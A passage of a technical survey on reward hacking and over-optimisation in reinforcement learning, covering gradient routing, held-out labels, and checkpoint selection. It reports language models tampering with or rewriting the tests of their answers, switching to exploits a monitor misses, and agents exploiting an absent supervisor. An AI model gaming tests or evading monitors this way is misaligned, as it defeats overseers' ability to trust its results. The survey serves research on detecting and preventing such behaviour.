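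With 1 percent of episodes labelled and half of those held out, this early stopping did slightly worse than gradient routing over eight runs. It also performed almost as well as gradient routing at most other label rates. The comparison across rates is approximate because makataomu and colleagues read the gradient-routing results off the published graph. They also chose the early-stopping settings at random in that comparison, so careful tuning might have improved the early-stopping results.

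Early stopping can only select a policy that plain training reaches before it gets worse. At some label rates, gradient routing earned more reward than plain training did at any point, so early stopping could not have matched it. Early stopping also uses labels that could have gone into training.

Makataomu and colleagues acknowledge that the held-out episodes must be representative, which is hard to achieve here. An agent that avoids flagged ghosts will do well in any held-out episode that displays the flags, however it behaves in episodes without them. Designers therefore need to label held-out episodes that look unlabelled to the agent, and to label enough of them to notice a decline.

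Cloud and colleagues present the experiment as scalable oversight, but Makataomu and colleagues, who replicated it, call it semi-supervised reinforcement learning in which the agent has more information than its supervisor. They do so because researchers now often use "scalable oversight" for methods that help people evaluate work they could not judge alone, such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a judge, and nothing in the diamond grid helps the evaluator. A few outcomes have perfect labels, the rest have a crude proxy, and the agent can tell which are which.

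This is partly a dispute about words, since Amodei and colleagues counted semi-supervised reinforcement learning as an approach to scalable oversight, but it affects which methods gradient routing has to outperform. Makataomu and colleagues suggest comparing gradient routing with a reward model trained on the labelled episodes and with a penalty for depending on the flag, though they tested neither.

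### Gradient routing in language models

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, apply the idea to language models with a monitor that detects some exploits and always misses others. The model can learn which exploits the monitor misses, so this resembles the flag. In one toy task, a small model answered simple questions, such as the colour of a banana, and earned an unintended bonus for words like "actually" and "indeed". The monitor caught "actually" but not "indeed", and when Ward and colleagues penalised the answers it caught, the model switched to "indeed".

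Ward and colleagues add two sets of neurons to an existing model. Both are active while the model attempts the main task. Responses that the monitor catches update only the "forget" set, and all others update both. The monitor's verdict doesn't change the reward for these responses. The forget set is removed after training, so during training they also run the model without it on separate "anchor" tasks, so that it learns to work that way.

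The experiment used Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and arithmetic puzzles in which the model could earn reward by tampering with the test of its answer. The monitor detected one kind of tampering. Penalising that kind eliminated it, but the model then used another kind in about 26 percent of responses. With gradient routing, tampering of every kind fell to nearly zero after the neurons in the forget set were removed. On a version of the puzzles that ruled out tampering, the model's success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Removing the same neurons from a model trained without routing left tampering at about 22 percent.

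Part of the explanation may be that the model was already earning its reward through the kind of tampering the monitor recognised, so it had little to gain from finding another. If so, the result depends on which exploit the model finds first. The method can also fail if the exploits the monitor catches have little in common with those it misses, or if the policy produces so many exploits that it rarely practises the intended task. Without the anchor training, performance on that task fell almost to zero in two of six toy environments. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose settings in which penalties fail, and did not measure how common such settings are.

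Poor behaviour when a supervisor is absent doesn't always mean that a model is exploiting the absence. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models a text version of the absent-supervisor grid without explaining its rules. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward but 13.4 on the hidden measure, which penalises the shortcut even when the supervisor is absent. However, all four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present. A gap between the two rewards therefore isn't enough to detect the problem that Leike and colleagues had in mind, and designers have to compare a model's actions with and without the supervisor.

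### What each remedy requires

Gradient routing and early stopping are the only remedies in this table that researchers have tested directly in the diamond grid:

| Remedy | What designers need |
|---|---|
| Choosing labels after the episode | A full record of every episode, and the ability to judge any of them |
| Removing cues | Knowledge of every cue that predicts a label |
| Penalising dependence on the flag | A known flag, a good estimate of its influence, and a corrected reward |
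| Reward model trained on labelled episodes | Predictions that remain accurate in unlabelled episodes |
| Gradient routing | Labelled examples of good and bad behaviour that the network can separate |
| Early stopping | Held-out labels for episodes that look unlabelled, and a policy that is good before it is bad |

Choosing which episodes to label only after they end prevents the system from knowing, while it acts, whether an episode will be labelled. On Arbital, Christiano notes that feedback can arrive long after a decision, so a person can spend hours judging a decision the system made in seconds. He also doubts that researchers would ever need cryptographic random numbers to keep the choice of episodes unpredictable. It is harder to ensure that evaluators can judge whichever episode is chosen. They can't if labels are available only for driving on closed courses, or only for mathematics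 questions. Decoupled feedback doesn't solve this, because it protects labels from corruption but doesn't supply missing ones.

Designers could instead hide the cues that predict whether an episode is labelled. *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients* (Cundy and Ermon, 2020) studies a similar problem, how to stop an agent's actions from revealing a sensitive fact. Deleting that fact from the agent's input fails if other inputs are correlated with it, as a postcode may be with race. Similarly, if only mathematics questions have answer keys, a question's subject reveals whether it has one, and the model can't answer the question without knowing its subject.

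A penalty can discourage the agent from using a cue that it still sees. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018) describes one for agents that should hide their goals. With the flag f in place of the goal, it becomes

β · E[KL(π(a|s, f) ‖ π₀(a|s))].

Here π₀ is the agent's average behaviour in state s across both values of the flag, KL measures how far the policy departs from that average, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the agent acts the same way with and without the flag, the penalty is zero.

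When labels are rare, this penalty is small even if the agent behaves completely differently in labelled and unlabelled episodes. Suppose the agent always chooses the diamond when the ghost has a flag and the ghost when it has no flag. Before multiplying by β, the average penalty for that choice is 0.69 at a label rate of 50 percent but only 0.056 at 1 percent, so β has to be large. Even a successful penalty only makes the agent act consistently. With the plain reward, it could still consistently choose a ghost one step nearer, so designers would need the doubly robust return as well.

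Cundy and Ermon instead penalise how much an action reveals about part of the state to an observer who can't see the rest. This penalty would miss the problem in the diamond grid. The positions are random, so the agent moves in each direction about equally often with and without flags, and a single move reveals almost nothing about whether flags are present. The 2018 penalty avoids this by comparing actions in the same state, but it misses cues that are part of the state. If a question's subject already reveals whether it has an answer key, a separate flag adds no information, and the penalty is zero however differently the model treats questions with and without a key.

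Both versions also depend on estimates that can be wrong. When Cundy and Ermon trained an agent to control a moving particle without revealing part of its position, the estimate used in training showed no leak, but a more flexible estimate showed one that grew later in the episode. Makataomu and colleagues warn that a policy might learn to exploit such an estimator, making it another faulty proxy.

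Designers could avoid having to measure the flag's influence by training a reward model on labelled diamonds and ghosts, leaving the flags out of its input, and using its predictions as the reward in every episode. In the grid, a few examples might be enough if the model's input showed which square the agent reached. The designers can't see this in unlabelled episodes, so the model would need the agent's own observations. In a more complex task, it would also have to predict rewards for kinds of episode that no label covers. The plant-watering robot's reward model was wrong about the cacti in such episodes.

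## Testing for over-optimisation with held-out labels

Any of these remedies can fail while the training reward keeps rising, so designers need to measure the true reward separately. They can do this with held-out labels, which are trusted labels that they use to measure performance but not to train. The basic test is to plot the average proxy reward and the average held-out true reward during training, and look for the point where the two curves diverge.

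### The two curves

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) ran this test on language models learning to answer medical and scientific questions. During training, a cheap language model judged each response against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for that question. The proxy reward was the weighted share of criteria the response met. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one, which cost 20 times as much, graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score stood in for the true reward.

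As an 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions, its scores from a weaker judge and a stronger judge both rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues don't interpret the size of the gap, because one judge may be stricter than the other. A fixed difference in strictness shifts a whole curve up or down, but it can't make one curve fall while the other rises. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* similarly points out that a proxy that always equals the true reward plus a constant ranks every response correctly, so optimising it does no harm.

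The stronger judge could also have become less reliable as the policy changed. Yang and colleagues therefore checked which criteria the weaker judge wrongly marked as met, and the pattern of errors suggested that the responses used template-like shortcuts. Human evaluators could also become less reliable. If an exploit fools the people who supply the held-out labels, both curves rise together and the test doesn't detect the over-optimisation.

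### What shape to expect

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to fit formulas to these curves for language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human evaluators. Smaller reward models learned from its judgements and served as proxies. Gao and colleagues measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, the quantity that a KL penalty charges for, and wrote d for its square root. Under reinforcement learning, the gain in true reward followed

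R = d(α − β log d).

They also studied best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. There the gain followed

R = d(α − βd).

In both formulas, α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly it wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

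Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain a fall in the true reward. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, where the reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting for a high proxy reward then selects partly for high noise, so the true reward rises only half as fast as the proxy, but it still rises. A widening gap may therefore be harmless while both are rising. A fall in the true reward suggests that the proxy overrates particular kinds of response.

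*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that under best-of-n and some similar methods, the average true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation increases. It can keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The proof covers selection among sampled responses, so the true reward could change direction more often under reinforcement learning.

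Khalaf and colleagues compare the fall to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. The more responses a designer samples, the more likely it is that the top-scoring one was chosen because its score was inflated. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found this in models that control robots. Khalaf and colleagues give an algorithm to find the turning point, but it needs samples of the true reward as well as the proxy.

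The turning point also depends on how much data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data and K is the KL divergence that designers allow. Once K passes roughly log M, further optimisation gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the comparisons raises that limit by only about 0.7. The predicted dependence on M closely fitted experiments with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, although for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

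Designers can't use this limit to decide at which training step to stop. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted sampled responses and did not train a policy, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n does. The formulas explain why a peak is likely, but designers still need labels to find it in a particular run.

### Labels have to come from the current policy

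A reward model can be accurate on its own test data and still reward the policy for worse responses. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the responses that a language model produced during training into two groups. Responses in the first group resembled the reward model's training data, while those in the second contained a word or word fragment that the data gave no support for at that point in the text. The reward model picked the better of two responses 75.9 percent of the time in the first group but only 58.1 percent in the second, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The share of responses in the second group grew as training continued.

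Good accuracy on the original preference data therefore does not guarantee the same on an optimised policy's outputs, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. Held-out labels must cover the policy's current outputs. If the policy can observe which episodes will be labelled, some held-out labels must also cover episodes that look unlabelled, as in the diamond grid.

### How many labels the test needs

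For right-or-wrong labels, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual 95 percent margin of error as

± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the measured accuracy and n the number of labels. At 80 percent accuracy, 100 labels give a margin of about 8 percentage points and 1,000 labels about 2.5. One hundred labels would reveal a fall like the 22 points on science questions. They could easily miss one like the fall on medical questions, where the average over the last 200 steps was 3 points below the peak.

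The test compares scores from two checkpoints, so the difference includes the noise from both. With 100 separate labels at each checkpoint, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 points. Using the same prompts at both checkpoints reduces the margin, because some prompts are hard for every version of the policy. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls back to about 8 points.

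Related labels provide less information than the same number of independent ones. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct margin of error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Similarly, labels for eight responses to each of 100 prompts provide less information than 800 independent labels.

The usual formula also gives margins that are too narrow when labels are few. In simulations from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), the formula's 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time with 100 labels. If every answer is right, the formula gives a margin of zero, even when there are only a few answers. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula that avoids both problems. For 80 right answers out of 100, the Wilson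 interval runs from about 71 to 87 percent.

If designers find no failures in 300 random labels, they can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 percent, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 labels without a failure. Random labelling is therefore a poor way to look for rare but severe exploits, such as an agent deleting its user's files.

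Designers have to search for such exploits directly. They can start with the responses that have the highest proxy rewards, since training pushes the policy towards them. They can also look for inputs that provoke the behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) warns that such searches can find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss real ones by looking in the wrong place. It proposes extrapolating from the probability of a behaviour on a modest set of test queries to much larger numbers of queries, which works only if the test queries resemble the later ones. Designers also have to exclude labels from a targeted search when they estimate the average true reward, unless they use weights to correct for each response's chance of selection.

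### How often to test

A policy can learn an exploit quickly. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a language model has to combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file but can also edit a second file that contains the test, so it can pass by changing the target or rewriting the test. The proxy reward measures whether the test passes. The true reward measures whether the answer solves the original problem, and Khalifa and colleagues used it only to evaluate the models.

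Of eight models trained directly by reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat. The researchers then tried fine-tuning the other six on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. They kept only examples that passed the test, but about 1.2 percent of these passed by cheating. After this fine-tuning, some models learned to exploit the proxy within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96 percent of problems, while Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all. As cheating spread, the true reward stalled in some models and fell in others.

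A designer who tested every 200 steps could have missed the whole change. Yang and colleagues tested every 20 steps and Wang every 25, so they had four or five measurements in the first 100 steps. But frequent testing requires many labels. Wang used 512 held-out responses at each of nine points in a run, for a total of 4,608 labels, while training at a label rate of 5 percent used about 1,300. If human evaluators had provided the labels, testing would have cost more than three times as much as labelling for training.

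Labels on randomly chosen training responses can give an early warning of over-optimisation without extra labelling, because the policy wrote each response before learning from its label. With 5 percent of responses labelled, Wang's runs collected about 160 such labels every 25 steps, enough to estimate the average label with a margin of error of roughly 6 points. Once training prompts repeat, this average may be too favourable, so designers still need held-out prompts.

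They can also space the tests by how much the policy has changed. To study how cheating develops, *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) examined checkpoints (saved versions of each model) at every gain of at least 0.05 in training reward, and always included the one with the highest reward. Where learning was sudden, the researchers saved checkpoints more often. A rule like this puts labels where the proxy is rising fastest, but it also needs a maximum interval between tests, because the true reward can fall while the proxy barely moves.

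Counting exploits can be more sensitive than comparing average rewards. Khalifa and colleagues counted answers that passed the test without solving the problem. The number of exploits can rise even while the average true reward improves, as happened with the drawer-opening robot, which increasingly acted on the wrong object.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Designers can use the same labels to decide which version of the policy to keep. *Don't stop me now* (2026) distinguishes two ways of doing this. Designers can finish training and then choose the checkpoint with the best held-out score, or they can stop early, commonly when the score has not improved for a set number of tests, and keep the best checkpoint so far.

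Wang compared ways of choosing among the nine checkpoints of each arithmetic run. Choosing by proxy alone took the checkpoint with the highest average proxy reward. Choosing by labels alone divided the labels equally among the checkpoints and compared their averages. The corrected estimate applied the doubly robust correction to each checkpoint's average proxy reward. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, compared with the best checkpoint:

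| Labels per run | Proxy alone | Labels alone | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12.9 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| 256 | 12.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 1,024 | 12.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

With 64 labels, each checkpoint gets only seven, so which one has the best average is largely due to chance. The proxy adds information about hundreds of unlabelled responses, and the labels remove its bias. By 1,024 labels, the correction no longer helps. Concentrating labels on the leading checkpoints did slightly worse than spreading them evenly, losing 3.2 points with 64 labels.

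The losses are averages over all 39 runs, most of which never over-optimised. In the proxy-only runs, where accuracy collapsed as the proxy reward rose, choosing by proxy would lead to far larger losses than the averages in the table.

The best checkpoint's measured score is usually higher than its true accuracy. Suppose nine checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 80 percent, and each is tested on a separate set of 100 labels. The highest score will be about 86 percent on average, by luck. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) compared the best checkpoint's score with the score at a fixed point in training, and the best was higher by an average of 1.7 to 2 points. Part of that difference may be real, since some checkpoints are better than others.

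The problem gets worse if designers keep using the same labels to adjust the KL penalty, rewrite the proxy or choose again, because they are then fitting their decisions to those particular prompts. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives a method for checking many successive choices against one held-out set that provably avoids this. A simpler precaution is to set aside some labels, use them once to measure the final policy, and report that figure.

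### From the pattern to the remedy

Different faults leave different patterns in the measurements:

| Pattern | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward rises, true reward falls, and the failures share a feature that the proxy favours | The policy is exploiting the proxy | Return to an earlier checkpoint, then fix the proxy or correct the reward with random labels |
| The reward model is accurate on old responses but not on new ones | The reward model is out of date | Label current responses and retrain it |
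| True reward goes up and down within the margin of error | Too few labels | Add labels, reuse the same prompts at each test, or use corrected estimates |
| True reward is high in episodes that look labelled and lower in those that look unlabelled | Behaviour depends on labelling | Choose labels after the episode, hide the cues, or use gradient routing |

The first two causes often occur together, but designers can tell them apart by labelling a sample of old responses as well as new ones. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned during its own training, before the policy changed, to give high scores to responses containing apologies. If the reward model is only out of date, retraining it on new feedback slows over-optimisation, but Wang and colleagues note in their survey that each round of retraining helps less than the one before.

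### Why stopping early is not a repair

Stopping at the peak keeps the policy from getting worse. It did so in the diamond grid, and it would have prevented the later collapse of the model that graded its own answers. But the proxy still rewards the exploit, so further training will lead the policy back to it. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) makes this criticism of early stopping in image generation. A KL penalty has much the same limitation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it made the true reward level off sooner but did not raise the true reward at a given KL divergence.

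Yang and colleagues tried to make the proxy harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30 to 50 percent of the rubric's criteria at each step, so that no shortcut raised the reward every time. For the 8-billion-parameter model on science questions, ignoring half the criteria raised the average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 percent, but the peak score only from 67.5 to 69.8 percent. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would therefore have given a better policy than continuing to train with this method.

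But performance may be low even at its peak. In Wang's proxy-only runs, stopping at the peak would still have left accuracy about 16 points below the level reached with the recalibrated doubly robust return and 5 percent of responses labelled.
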